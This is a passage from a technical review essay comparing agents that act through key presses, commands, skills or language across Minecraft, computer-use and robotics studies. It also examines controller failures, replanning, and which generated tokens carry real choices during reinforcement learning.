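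All the agents that found diamonds had some source of guidance about which tools to make and in what order. VPT, DreamerV3 and the contest winner received rewards for the intermediate items, and Dreamer 4 followed a list that people had written. The language agents drew on pretraining, and *Ghost in the Minecraft* also used recipes and a wiki. Language was one of several ways to supply a plan, but it was easier to reuse for new goals. With the same scripts and planning method, *Ghost in the Minecraft* obtained all 262 items that Zhu and colleagues tested, most of which have nothing to do with diamonds. To pursue a different item, it needed a new written goal, while VPT would have needed a new reward and more training.

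## Does the same model do better when its actions are larger?

The agents that found diamonds differed in their models, their controls and what they could perceive, so we can't isolate the effect of larger actions from their results. A better test keeps the same model and varies whether it writes key presses, short commands or whole skills. In such tests, run in Minecraft and on ordinary computers, larger actions helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Agents that use small actions have caught up when they had more training.

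### Five kinds of action in one game

In *OpenHA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built five Minecraft agents from the same vision-language model, which reads images as well as text. All five learned by imitating recordings of human play, but each wrote its actions in a different form. One wrote key presses and mouse movements. The others wrote larger actions, which a separate, smaller network turned into key presses. The table gives average success rates over more than 800 short tasks.

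| What the model writes | Example | Finding and mining | Crafting | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key presses | hold W and move the mouse slightly | 27.0% | 25.8% | 10.0% |
| Motion phrases | "Go forward, Turn left" | 27.4% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Grounded commands | mine the oak log at this point on the screen | 37.1% | 6.7% | 26.5% |
| Named skills | "chop down trees" | 11.3% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| Learned codes | one of 15,000 symbols that stand for recorded stretches of play | 24.4% | 3.0% | 8.5% |

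No form of action was best everywhere, and success didn't rise with the size of the action. Named skills, the most abstract actions in the table, did badly in every category, though they had the best result on one task, chopping down trees, with 95% success.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each form of action can express. A controller for named skills has to learn what every object's name means. A grounded command gives a position on the screen, so one controller can mine whatever is there. A motion phrase can't pick out an item in a crafting menu, so the agent that used motion phrases never crafted anything.

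The comparison has some weaknesses. Each form of action needed its own controller, so a low score may reflect a poor controller more than a poor form of action. The key-press agent also trained on more than twice as many tokens as the agents with larger actions. These tasks take a few hundred steps, compared with about 24,000 for a diamond pickaxe, so they can't show what larger actions do for very long tasks.

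### A larger action as a thought

A model can also write a larger action and then carry it out itself, without a separate controller. In what Wang and colleagues call Chain of Action, the model first writes something like "approach the sheep at this point" as a short piece of reasoning, then writes the key presses. The model still chooses every key press, so it makes no fewer decisions, and each decision takes longer. The agent with grounded commands ran at 5.6 frames per second with a separate controller and at 1.2 when it wrote everything itself.

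The results were mixed for agents that trained on one kind of larger action. With motion phrases, success in combat rose from 4.3% to 15.8% when the model replaced the controller. With grounded commands, it fell from 26.5% to 14.8%. (Another table in the paper shows gains for both, but it appears to use figures from an agent that trained on several kinds of action.)

That broader agent, also called OpenHA, learned from key presses, motion phrases and grounded commands together. When it wrote only key presses, it succeeded at 31.9% of its combat tasks, compared with 10.0% for an agent trained on key presses alone with almost the same number of training tokens. Writing a grounded command first made little difference. Its success rate was then 29.8% in combat, and in the other categories it was two or three points higher than with key presses only. So the larger actions seem to have helped mainly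 as training data.

*3A-VLA* (2026) supports this interpretation. During training, its model predicts key presses, keywords for the player's intention, and a coarse map of the scene. During play, it outputs only key presses. It scored slightly higher than OpenHA in all three categories, so learning to describe behaviour at a higher level can evidently help an agent even when it acts only through key presses.

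### Learning when to change level

The best size of action can vary within a task. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent called CrossHA to choose among key presses, motion phrases and grounded commands at each step. Training had three stages:

1. The model imitated recordings that used all the forms.
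2. It practised single steps and earned a reward whenever its action matched the human player's, whichever form it used.
3. It attempted 30 complete tasks, ten from each category, and earned 1 for success, minus a small penalty for every token it wrote.

If two attempts both succeed, the penalty favours the shorter one, which encourages the agent to write one brief command instead of a long list of key presses. However, tokens are only a rough measure of decisions. He and colleagues also kept the penalty in all their tests, so its separate effect is unclear.

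They also trained agents that use a single form of action with the same kind of reinforcement learning. Comparing against these agents is fairer than the paper's main comparison, which includes many agents trained only to imitate recordings.

| Agent | Success on the 30 training tasks | Success on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Key presses only | 70.1% | 42.4% |
| Motion phrases only | 61.9% | 39.1% |
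| Grounded commands only | 52.6% | 39.4% |
| All forms, without stage 2 | 54.5% | 39.7% |
| All forms (CrossHA) | 68.8% | 49.1% |

After reinforcement learning, key presses were the best single form of action overall, on the training tasks and on new ones. Being able to switch between forms gave no clear advantage until the agent had also practised choosing a form one step at a time. With that practice, CrossHA beat the key-press agent by nearly seven points on new tasks. Some of this lead may come from its more varied training data, since each single-form agent started from only part of the data.

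CrossHA's choices of action type were sensible. When hunting a sheep, it mostly used motion phrases to search, then a mix of action types to get close, and finally grounded commands and key presses to attack. When crafting, it used key presses to open the recipe book, which always takes the same steps, and grounded commands to find the right item.

### The case for keyboard and mouse

*Game-TARS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which shares its first author with OpenHA, argues against larger actions altogether. Its agent can move the mouse, click and press keys, all of which work in any game or program. The developers could therefore train one model on about 20,000 hours of play from hundreds of games, along with other data, without designing new actions for each game.

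With little training data, agents that used grounded actions did better than the keyboard-and-mouse agent. With more Minecraft data, the keyboard-and-mouse agent nearly caught up, reaching 42% success. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised its success rate to 65%, and adding images, text and recordings of other kinds of agents raised it to 72%.

This is good evidence that small actions make it easier to combine data from many sources. It doesn't show that they are better for the same amount of data, because the agents with grounded actions never received the data from other games. Enough relabelling might have helped them too.

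*Game-TARS* also addresses long runs of key presses that involve no real choice. More than 90% of the actions in its recordings repeat the one before. Training gave an action full weight when it changed and halved the weight with each repetition. In a test of this method, success in combat rose from 14.5% to 22.2%. The model became worse at predicting actions overall, but much better at predicting the ones that differed from the previous step. Training can therefore give more weight to the few moments that matter without making the actions larger.

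Reinforcement learning strengthens the case for small actions. *GROW* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) started from the same family and size of model as OpenHA, used only keyboard and mouse controls, and trained the model by reinforcement learning on eight tasks. On other tasks, success rose from 21.3% to 68.2% in crafting and from 19.8% to 47.5% in combat. The long horizon still mattered, because overall crafting success fell from 68.4% to 34.9% when the discount factor was lowered from 0.995 to 0.9, which gave early actions less credit for success.

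### Several key presses at a time

Wu and colleagues' agent uses a simple form of temporal abstraction called action chunking, which needs no words or separate controller. The model looks at the screen and outputs four steps at once. Its crafting tasks take 248 steps on average, so it makes about 62 decisions per task. A chunk is like an option that can start anywhere and always stops after a fixed number of steps, except that the model composes a new sequence each time instead of choosing one from a fixed set.

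Chunking can make search easier if the model has learned that some chunks are much more likely than others. For example, an agent that has a 50% chance of attacking at each step will almost never make the 60 attacks in a row that it needs to get a log in Minecraft. If it instead had a 50% chance of choosing a chunk of four attacks, it would need only 15 of those choices in a row, which happens about once in 33,000 tries. Chunking doesn't make blind search easier, because the agent can still write every possible sequence of steps.

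The disadvantage is that the agent can't react until the chunk ends. Four steps of Minecraft last only a fifth of a second, but a batch of clicks on a computer can go badly wrong if an unexpected window opens after the first click. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that batches safe combinations of actions, such as a series of keyboard shortcuts or a command followed by a wait. It averaged 135.8 steps on long computer tasks, substantially fewer than two rival models, but it could also use the command line, so batching explains only part of the difference.

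Chunks also let a slow model keep up with an environment that changes while it is writing. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, trained an ordinary vision-language model to control two simulated robot arms by writing actions as text. The model took about 0.4 seconds to write an action, but each action could last longer than that, so the model was idle 70% of the time. It succeeded in 56% of attempts, close to the 59% achieved by a specialised robot model trained on the same demonstrations.

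None of these experiments varied only the length of the chunk. They show that chunking can work, but not how much of an agent's success comes from it.

### Clicking or writing commands

On a computer, an agent can look at the screen and click. It can also type commands or call an application programming interface (API), a set of operations that one program offers to others. Renaming 200 files with the mouse takes hundreds of clicks, while one command can rename them all.

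*OpenComputer* (2026) offers the most direct comparison, testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 343 tasks with clicks and with commands. The model succeeded in 73.0% of tasks with clicks and 67.2% with commands, but clicking took an average of 622 seconds per task, compared with 141 seconds for commands. Commands did better on the PowerPoint tasks in *PPT-Eval* (2026), where Claude 4.5 Opus succeeded in 62% of tasks when it used code and a prepared set of PowerPoint instructions. The three leading models that worked through the screen, including Claude 4.5 Opus, succeeded in 39% to 45%.

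Agents that can both click through an interface and call tools or APIs usually do better than agents limited to one method. *MCPWorld* (2025) compared agents that could only click, only call tools, or do either. *Beyond Browsing* (2024) found that an agent combining API calls with browsing beat both single-method agents on every test website, and that it used both methods in 77.7% of tasks. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) puts that agent's advantage over browsing alone at more than 24%.

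| Comparison | Clicking | Commands or tools | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenComputer* | 73.0% | 67.2% | not tested |
| *PPT-Eval* | 39–45% | 62% | not tested |
| *MCPWorld* | 70.7% | 53.2% | 75.1% |

An agent may do worse with commands than with clicks because it lacks the right commands. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) compared the two methods on 440 desktop tasks, with the same starting conditions and checks for both. The best clicking agent succeeded in 59.1% of tasks and the best command-line agent in 48.2%, although they used different models. When the researchers expanded the set of commands, the command-line agent's success rate rose to 69.3%. They used the programs that check the tasks to guide what they added, so the gain may be smaller on new tasks. Still, the size of the gain suggests that missing commands were a bigger problem than the model's ability to plan.

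Aggarwal and Welleck tested whether the same model does better when it calls an API than when it clicks buttons, with both methods triggering the same operations. Their agents navigated buildings and identified objects in 3D scenes and videos. Across four kinds of task, the two methods scored within four points of each other, and each scored higher on two. Writing an action as text therefore gives no clear advantage in itself. The larger differences in the other studies probably come from which operations each method makes available and what the agent can see.

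### Do stronger models still need designed actions?

The history of coding agents suggests that a model may not do better with larger actions. SWE-agent, from 2024, gave a language model special commands for viewing, searching and editing files. Later minimal agents, such as mini-SWE-agent, gave the model only a shell, the program that runs typed commands. But models were improving over the same period, so this history can't show how much the special commands mattered.

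A shell also provides large actions. One short command can search every file in a project, and another can run all its tests. *Terminal Agents* (2026) adds that a shell reports its results as text, including error messages and codes that show whether a command worked, which suits a model that reads and writes text. The minimal agents gave up actions designed for language models but kept the large actions that programmers had already built for themselves.

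Stronger models have also become much better at clicking. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for a standard set of desktop tasks, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% without coding actions. Qwen-UI-Agent, which can click and use commands, reached 79.5%. A strong model can therefore complete many ordinary tasks without larger actions.

But strong models still use larger actions when they have the choice. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 made meaningful use of code, files or APIs in 103 of 108 long tasks, often alongside clicking. The count includes tasks that the model failed, so it shows only what the model tried.

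### Where one command replaces many choices

Larger actions seem to help most when a task repeats the same operation many times. To add up the payments in a long list, an agent that operates a phone through its screen has to scroll, read each payment and keep a running total. A command-line agent can do it with one database query, however long the list is.

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested 45 phone tasks of this sort. The command-line agents took 10.7 steps on average, about half as many as the screen agents, and they all succeeded more often. Their success rate was about 52 percentage points higher on tasks that required adding up or ranking items, and 41 points higher on tasks that required filtering by several conditions. The researchers chose tasks that favour commands, and the two groups used different models, so these figures don't describe phone use in general, but they do show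 which tasks benefit most from commands.

The results from *MCPWorld* fit this pattern. As tasks required more steps on the screen, the success rate of the clicking agent fell by 55%, compared with 23% for the agent that only called tools and 39% for the one that could do both. But for tasks of five to ten steps, adding tools to a clicking agent made it less successful.

Taking fewer, larger actions doesn't always give an agent fewer ways to fail. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) points out that commands give clearer feedback than a screen but have larger effects that are harder to reverse. An agent that deletes files one at a time can notice a mistake after the first file, while one wrong command can delete a whole folder. The number of steps is therefore an unreliable guide to decision depth, even for a single model, because one large action can combine several consequential choices.

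## What happens when the skill beneath an instruction fails?

An instruction spares an agent some decisions only if the controller carries it out. If the controller drops something, gets stuck or stops too early, the planner must handle details that the instruction was supposed to hide. This is abstraction leakage, and it threatens the argument's second premise, that a controller carries out language-level actions reliably.

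### One planner, two controllers

The clearest measurement of leakage comes from DEPS, an early language agent for Minecraft. In DEPS, a language model breaks each goal into subgoals, and a separate network, trained to imitate recorded play, carries them out (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023, *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*). With this learned controller, DEPS obtained a diamond in 0.6% of trials. With an "oracle" controller, an idealised one that is assumed to work, it succeeded in 60%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck was the controller rather than the plans.

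The success rates for single skills show how failures compound. Within its time limit, the learned controller got an oak log in 39% of attempts, cobblestone in 95%, three pieces of iron ore in 16% and, once it had an iron pickaxe, a diamond in 35%. Smelting worked 80% of the time, and crafting at a table 90%. A minimal route to a diamond uses each of the first five skills once and the crafting table four times. Multiplying the rates for these steps gives about 1%, close to the 0.6% measured for the whole task. The match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out DEPS's ability to retry failed steps, which raises the chance of success, and its need for more than one log, which lowers it.

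A better planner helped only a little. Replacing the original language model, Codex, with GPT-4 raised success on 13 tasks that require iron from 12.6% to just 16.4%. In a text version of the game, which has recipes and mining rules but needs no controller, DEPS with Codex completed 70% of such tasks. It still failed to get a diamond there half the time, so its plans were often flawed too.

### Fifteen skills in a row

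A task that needs many skills can often fail even when each skill is reliable. If a task takes 15 skills, each works 95% of the time and the failures are independent, all 15 work with probability 0.95^15, or about 46%. Allowing one retry per skill cuts each skill's chance of failure from 5% to 0.25%, which raises the chance of completing the task to about 96%. The agent would need fewer than one retry per run on average.

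This calculation assumes that the agent notices every failure, that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, and that the failed attempt did no lasting damage. The table shows what happens when these assumptions hold only some of the time.

| After a skill fails | Chance of completing all 15 |
|---|---|
| The agent never retries | 46% |
| The agent can always retry once | 96% |
| The agent can retry after half of its failures | 67% |
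| The agent recovers from 31% of its failures | 59% |

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, ran 320 trials on a cheap robot arm with four models that turn camera images into movements. The model that recovered most often did so in 8 of 26 cases (31%), and the worst did so in 1 of 31. The samples are small and the hardware is imprecise, but recovery was far from guaranteed in these trials.

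Failures are often correlated. The DEPS controller found one piece of iron ore in 40% of attempts, so if each find were independent, it would get three pieces in about 6% of attempts. It got three in 16%, with the same time limit, probably because some starting points have plenty of ore nearby and others have none. This correlation makes a run of successes more likely but retries less useful, because the second attempt usually meets the same obstacle as the first.

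Some failures can't be undone. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) points out that a planner that backtracks must know which actions it can reverse. The paper tests such a planner on a block-stacking puzzle, where every action has an exact opposite. Fewer of a robot's actions can be reversed exactly. The 30 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot in *Mind2Act World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) include carrying a tray of loose balls. If a ball leaves its circle, the attempt ends, even if the ball rolls back. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 30 attempts at this task and failed each one while lifting the tray.

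### How a leak adds decisions

A skill can end in a state that the plan didn't anticipate. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) gives the example of a robot that is supposed to put a sponge in a pot but leaves it on the rim. The next instruction may then make no sense, and the planner has to decide whether to push the sponge, pick it up again or carry on. Smaller errors matter too. In *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), language models controlling a simulated arm often noted afterwards that it had moved less far than commanded, and suggested checking its actual position. The models may have been wrong about why they failed, but a planner that has to check the arm's position is no longer working only at the level of instructions.

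It is worse when the agent wrongly believes that a skill has worked. For example, a robot arm may close its gripper without grasping the object, then move to the box anyway. Yu and Qiu found this sort of mismatch between the robot's apparent beliefs and its real situation in 16 of the 35 failed trials of their most successful model. More capable agents make a similar mistake when they stop. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, describe agents that end a task before its goal is met. They note that a robot may not end up seated even after it walks up to a chair and issues a "sit" command. A planner that can't rely on reports of success needs a check after every instruction, so 15 instructions add 15 judgements, each of which could be wrong.

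Some skills also have preconditions that the agent can't see. In Mind2Act World, GPT-6 Astra chose positions for the robot's hands, and a motion planner worked out how to reach them or rejected them as impossible. An instruction to grasp a cup doesn't specify which positions the arm can reach. The agent often responded to rejections by giving up. It chose to stop in 459 of its 589 failed attempts, and in 264 of those it had used at most 100 of its 150 allowed decisions.

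When something interrupts a skill, the planner has to resume it later. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026) tests this on long tasks for teams of robots. GPT-6.1 Sol resumed suspended work 57% of the time, and two small open models never did.

A controller that is still learning causes a different problem. If "get iron" fails nine times out of ten, a planner that learns from experience will avoid it. If the controller later improves, the planner won't learn this unless it tries the instruction again. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem in 2019 by training the controller first, but a controller trained that way can't adapt to the instructions the planner later needs.

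### Choosing instructions that are likely to work

One remedy is to avoid instructions that will probably fail. For each of its skills, SayCan, a robot system from 2022, combined the language model's estimate of how useful the skill would be as the next step with an estimate of how likely the robot was to carry it out from where it was. Wang and colleagues describe this as weighting the language model's choices by learned value functions.

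Suppose someone asks the robot to wipe up a spill. The model gives "pick up the sponge" a score of 0.6 and "go to the counter" a score of 0.3. No sponge is within reach, so the estimated chances of success are 0.05 and 0.9. Multiplying each score by its chance of success gives 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the counter. In the options framework, the estimated chance of success serves as an initiation set that is graded rather than yes-or-no.

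DEPS has a related component that chooses between subgoals when several could come next. It predicts how many steps each would take from the agent's current position and picks the quickest. This raised average success from 39% to 49% over 71 Minecraft tasks, and from 4.6% to 12.6% on the 13 tasks that require iron. Part of the benefit came from saving time, since every task had a time limit.

Neither method helps much when every route to the goal requires the same weak skill. Both also evaluate only the next skill, so they may select an easy step that leads to a hard one.

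### Replanning and false beliefs

After a failure, DEPS describes the situation in text and asks the language model to explain what went wrong and write a new plan. On basic tasks such as making a wooden door, the success rate rose from 29% with no replanning to 51% with one round and 80% with five. On the iron tasks, five rounds raised it only from 0.6% to 2.9%, and seven or eight rounds, which filled the prompt, raised it to 12.6%. Replanning can correct a missing tool or ingredient, but it can't improve the controller's ability to find ore.

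A comparison in a text-based household world, where any valid command works, supports this reading. On ten tasks, such as heating a cup and putting it away, the planner succeeded in 10% of attempts without replanning, 52% with replanning, and 76% when it also received descriptions and explanations of its failures.

The planner may have the wrong idea about the world as well as a poor controller, and a bare report of failure doesn't reveal which is to blame. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, built an agent called XENON that tries to tell the two apart using only success or failure:

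1. The agent tries to obtain an item by mining, crafting or smelting, with the ingredients it believes it needs.
2. It counts the successes and failures of each action for that item, and rules out an action once the failures exceed the successes by two.
3. If it has ruled out all three actions, it concludes that its belief about the ingredients is wrong, and substitutes the ingredients of similar items it has already made.
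4. It clears the counts for that item and starts again.

With a perfect controller in a text version of Minecraft, XENON learned the correct requirements for 97% of 67 items. When the language model had to correct its own beliefs about ingredients instead, the figure was 57%, only slightly better than the 53% for an agent that never corrected them.

But with a learned controller in the full game, XENON reached only about 60%. One reason may be that, under the counting rule, a weak controller's failures can make a correct action look wrong. If the controller completes a correct action 95% of the time, its first two attempts will both fail 0.25% of the time. If it completes the action only 40% of the time, both will fail 36% of the time.

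Lee and colleagues saw an extreme case with items made from redstone, a material found deep underground. When they gave the agent the correct requirements, it made these items in 75% of attempts. When it had to discover the requirements, it made none, because its experiments required large amounts of many materials, which the same controller could not collect.

Still, careful planning can compensate for much unreliability. Given the correct requirements, XENON obtained diamonds in 75% of attempts, compared with 10% for Lee and colleagues' reproduction of an earlier agent with the same language model and requirements. XENON reuses actions that have worked before. When the controller makes no progress, XENON can also issue a temporary instruction, such as getting out of the water. The planner handles such problems well, but it has to make an extra decision about something that "get iron" was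 meant to cover.

### Skills written as code

*Tree of Options* (2026) uses a language model to suggest temporally extended actions, predict the state in which each would end, and write code to carry out the ones the agent selects. The agent selects them using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible sequences of actions and spends more effort on the promising ones.

Predicting the results of whole options gives errors fewer chances to accumulate than planning one primitive action at a time. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, its chance of getting 500 steps in a row right is less than 1%. If it instead predicts the results of five options, each with 90% accuracy, it gets all five right 59% of the time. In Minecraft, the method did substantially better than earlier language-model planners on long tasks.

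Like Voyager's programs, the code can include a stopping rule and check for a pickaxe before digging. Leakage can still occur because the search plans around what "get iron" should achieve, and the generated code may do something different.

### Which part of a robot fails?

To test the second premise in robotics, researchers need to separate failed plans from failed movements. *Guardian* (2025) defines a planning error as breaking a task into the wrong steps, and an execution error as failing to complete a step. By these definitions, execution is now often the larger problem, but the relative share of each error type depends heavily on the planner.

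*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) compares two systems on real robots. Both used the same controller, a vision-language-action model, which converts images and instructions into movements. One used a general-purpose model as its planner, and the other used a model trained to reason about physical scenes. The table shows how often each kind of failure occurred.

| Failure | General-purpose planner | Robotics planner |
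|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Controller didn't complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from better planning. But the controller's own failures also fell by almost a third, even though the controller hadn't changed. Perhaps the better planner gave instructions that were easier to follow. If so, a skill's reliability depends on the planner, so one can't measure it once and use that figure in the arithmetic above.

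Newer general models plan much better, so execution is now the more common point of failure. In Mind2Act World, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52.7% of tasks that mainly test memory and reasoning, 39.0% of tasks that state what to do but demand precise or well-timed movement, and 12.0% of tasks that combine the two. If each combined task required one success of each kind, and the two were independent, the combined rate would be about 21%, though the combined tasks are also longer. Execution caused the first unrecoverable error in 55.3% of the model's failures, most commonly through a lost or failed grasp.

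Huang, Wu and colleagues trace many of these failures to the size of the actions. The motion tool plans a complete movement and carries it out without using new observations, so the agent can't respond if a domino starts to tip partway through. The larger action removes decisions that the agent needed to make. In 21 of 30 attempts at a domino task, GPT-6 Astra knocked dominoes over while placing them. The tasks are feasible, since a scripted controller with full access to the simulator completed every one.

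The pattern is less uniform in the study by Huang, Zhao and colleagues, which covers ten models. OpenAI's Astra completed 80.3% of planning tasks, which supply ready-made operations, but only 41.8% of tasks that require it to control a robot. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 48.4% and 47.8%, respectively. These results show that strong planning doesn't guarantee strong control, or the reverse, though the gap between a model's two scores doesn't measure execution alone because the two sets contain different tasks.

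Another approach is to have one model do both jobs, as OpenHA can in Minecraft. The controller in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* can also work alone, writing the next step in words before it moves. In one run, a water bottle slipped from a robot's right hand and landed near its left, and the next step the model wrote was to pick it up with the left hand. No separate component had to detect the failure and report it. Writing steps in words improved the model's progress on multi-step tasks. But on harder tasks it reached at most 44% progress alone, while the same controller with the robotics planner often came close to 80%. The single model was smaller and trained mainly to produce movements, so this result is better evidence for the value of a knowledgeable planner than for or against training the two parts together.

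### Are software tools more reliable?

A defender of the argument can reply that motor skills are the wrong test, because most language agents work with software rather than robot arms. A file search involves no physical movement that could go wrong. A command that fails usually returns an error message, and programmers have good ways to undo a bad edit. On this view, the second premise is nearly true for tool calls, even though it is doubtful for robots.

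Evidence from the planning tasks of Huang, Zhao and colleagues, in which agents act by writing code, partly supports this. Claude Opus 5.5 hit a code or interface error in 105 of 157 episodes but still completed 48 of those 105 (46%), barely below its overall rate. Gemini 4 Argon hit errors in 28 episodes and completed 16 of them. The agents that finished Minecraft also did so despite frequent program errors.

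Tool calls do fail, perhaps not much less often than a good motor skill. If we assume 20 independent calls per episode, a 5% error rate per call would produce at least one error in about two-thirds of episodes, as happened with Opus. Many of Opus's errors were probably mistakes in the model's own code. The important difference from motor failures is that software failures tend to be easy to see and repair, which a retry requires.

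A skill can fail without producing an error. *ASPERA* (2025) tested models that write programs to carry out complicated requests. Weaker models produced more programs that crashed. Among stronger models' failures, a larger share came from programs that ran without error but did the wrong thing, usually because the model had missed some detail of the request. Fixing a crash often wasn't enough, because the program would still have given the wrong result. An agent that retries only when it gets an error message will miss failures that don't produce one.

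Some apparent failures of execution begin earlier. *Agent S* (2024) examined 39 execution errors made by an agent that operated a computer through its screen, and traced 46% of them to a bad plan or to choosing the wrong thing on the screen. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) warns that even individually valid database operations can cause irreversible damage if an agent performs them in the wrong order.

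Software therefore comes much closer than robotics to satisfying the second premise, at least if the premise only requires that a tool do what the agent told it to do. In the billing example, the editor made exactly the change the agent requested, and the change broke another test. A more reliable editor would not have helped, because the agent chose the wrong edit.

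## Where are the real choices inside generated text?

The agent in the billing example makes 12 tool calls but writes about 5,000 tokens, and it chooses its faulty edit while writing them, before it calls the editor. Typing the same repair takes about 1,200 key presses, so if every token were a real choice, acting in language would involve more decisions than typing. Language therefore shortens the decision horizon only if a small number of tokens determine almost all the others.

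Researchers have looked for the tokens where a model makes a real choice mainly in solutions to mathematics problems, because a program can check the final answer. A small share of the tokens accounts for most of the accuracy a model gains from reinforcement learning. But when a solution is several thousand tokens long, a small share can still be hundreds, and it is hard to tell how many of those affect the answer.

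### Token entropy

At each position, a language model gives a probability p to every token in its vocabulary. Token entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

H = −Σ p · ln p

Suppose a model has written "due on 28" and gives "February" a probability of 0.98 and two other tokens 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.11, so the model is nearly certain. At the start of the next sentence, it gives "So" 0.5, "The" 0.3 and "Wait" 0.2. The entropy is now 1.03, about the same as for a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

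In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the model Qwen3-8B solve problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, and calculated the entropy of its next-token distribution at more than a million positions. Just over half of the positions had entropy below 0.01. With two candidate tokens, that means a split of at least 99.87% to 0.13%. Only a fifth had entropy above 0.672, which is roughly the entropy of a 60/40 split between two tokens.

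The tokens with the lowest average entropy were mostly word endings, fragments of code and pieces of mathematical expressions. Those with the highest included "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose", which often begin a new step or change the direction of the reasoning. Wang, Yu and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because the solution seems to branch at them.

Even if only a fifth of the tokens are forking tokens, the billing repair would contain 1,000 of them, or more than 80 for each tool call. Either most of them don't matter or the task has far more than three real choices.

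To test whether forking tokens matter, the researchers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks from its candidate tokens, separately for forking tokens and for the rest. Lowering it at forking tokens hurt the model's contest scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it elsewhere could make the model write nonsense, and gave much worse scores than raising it at forking tokens.

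Arithmetic explains part of this result. Lowering the temperature can hardly affect a token with a probability of 99.87%, but raising it from 1 to 2 increases the chance of choosing an unlikely alternative from 0.13% to about 3.5%. Across 100 such tokens, the chance of doing so at least once rises from 12% to 97%. The test therefore shows that randomness does less harm at forking tokens, but it doesn't show that those tokens determine the answer.

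### Learning from a fifth of the tokens

Developers usually train models on such problems by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts each problem several times, and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely. Wang, Yu and colleagues updated the model using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

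| Model size (parameters) | Training on all tokens | Training on the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| 14 billion | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| 32 billion | 66.6% | 70.7% |

The smallest model did about as well as before, and the larger ones improved. On the 2025 contest, the largest model's score rose from 45.6% to 56.7%. The smallest model did much worse when trained only on the other four-fifths of the tokens.

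Ignoring near-certain tokens does no harm partly because they have little effect on training anyway. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* that, other things being equal, a token's direct effect on the model's output scores is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.999 therefore has 1/500 of the effect of one with a probability of 0.5. This doesn't explain why ignoring near-certain tokens helps larger models, which Wang, Yu and colleagues attribute to better exploration.

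Reinforcement learning also left most of the uncertain positions where they were. After this training, the 14-billion-parameter model shared about 87% of its highest-entropy positions with its base model, which had only been through pretraining. So pretraining largely determines where a model is uncertain, and reinforcement learning mostly changes what it does at those positions.

### Borrowing tokens from a trained model

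A more direct test is to change some of the tokens and see whether the answers change. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, did this with a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and a version they had trained by reinforcement learning. Training raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the two models write solutions together:

1. Both models read the problem and everything written so far, and each ranks the possible next tokens.
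2. If they agree on the most likely token, the base model picks the next token at random from its own probabilities, as it normally would.
3. If they disagree, the trained model's top token goes into the text.
4. Both models continue from there.

The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and accuracy rose to 18.4%. This increase was 90.5% of the improvement from training, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%. On an easier benchmark, the method recovered 87% to 107% of the improvement for three pairs of models, one of them from a different family.

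These solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 borrowed tokens. If each were an independent choice between two options, there would be 2^250 possible combinations, or about 10^75, far more than the 10^60 sequences in the 100-move grid example. The corrections are a small share of the text, but if they were all real choices, the solution would still be a very long task.

The opening word alone had a large effect. The trained model began all 1,920 joint solutions with "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with "Alright" and write the rest itself, it scored 13.2%, recovering 35% of the improvement from training. This may have little to do with choosing an approach to the problem. In 43% of cases, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", so the base model may have been about to continue the conversation's formatting instead of answering. Starting with "Alright, I" gave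 only 11.6%, though the base model's own score varied by about two points between runs.

The later tokens added another 5.2 percentage points, more than the opening did. When the base model instead used its own most likely token wherever the two models disagreed, it gained only 1.5 points over the opening alone.

Fixed rules for imitating the trained model did worse still. The trained model writes "Wait" about six times per solution, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. In one successful joint solution, the base model had just added 404 and 405, and a "Wait" from the trained model led to a check for double counting. But when a rule inserted "Wait" every time the base model wrote a heading straight after a formula, accuracy fell to 4.5%. The benefit comes from checking at the right moment, and a short list of useful words can't identify that moment.

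### The count depends on the two models

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a trained model's tokens into a base model's solutions, and vice versa, wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount. They used Qwen2.5-32B as the base model, and two versions of it trained by different methods, SimpleRL and DAPO. The table shows roughly how many token swaps per solution it took to match the other model's accuracy.

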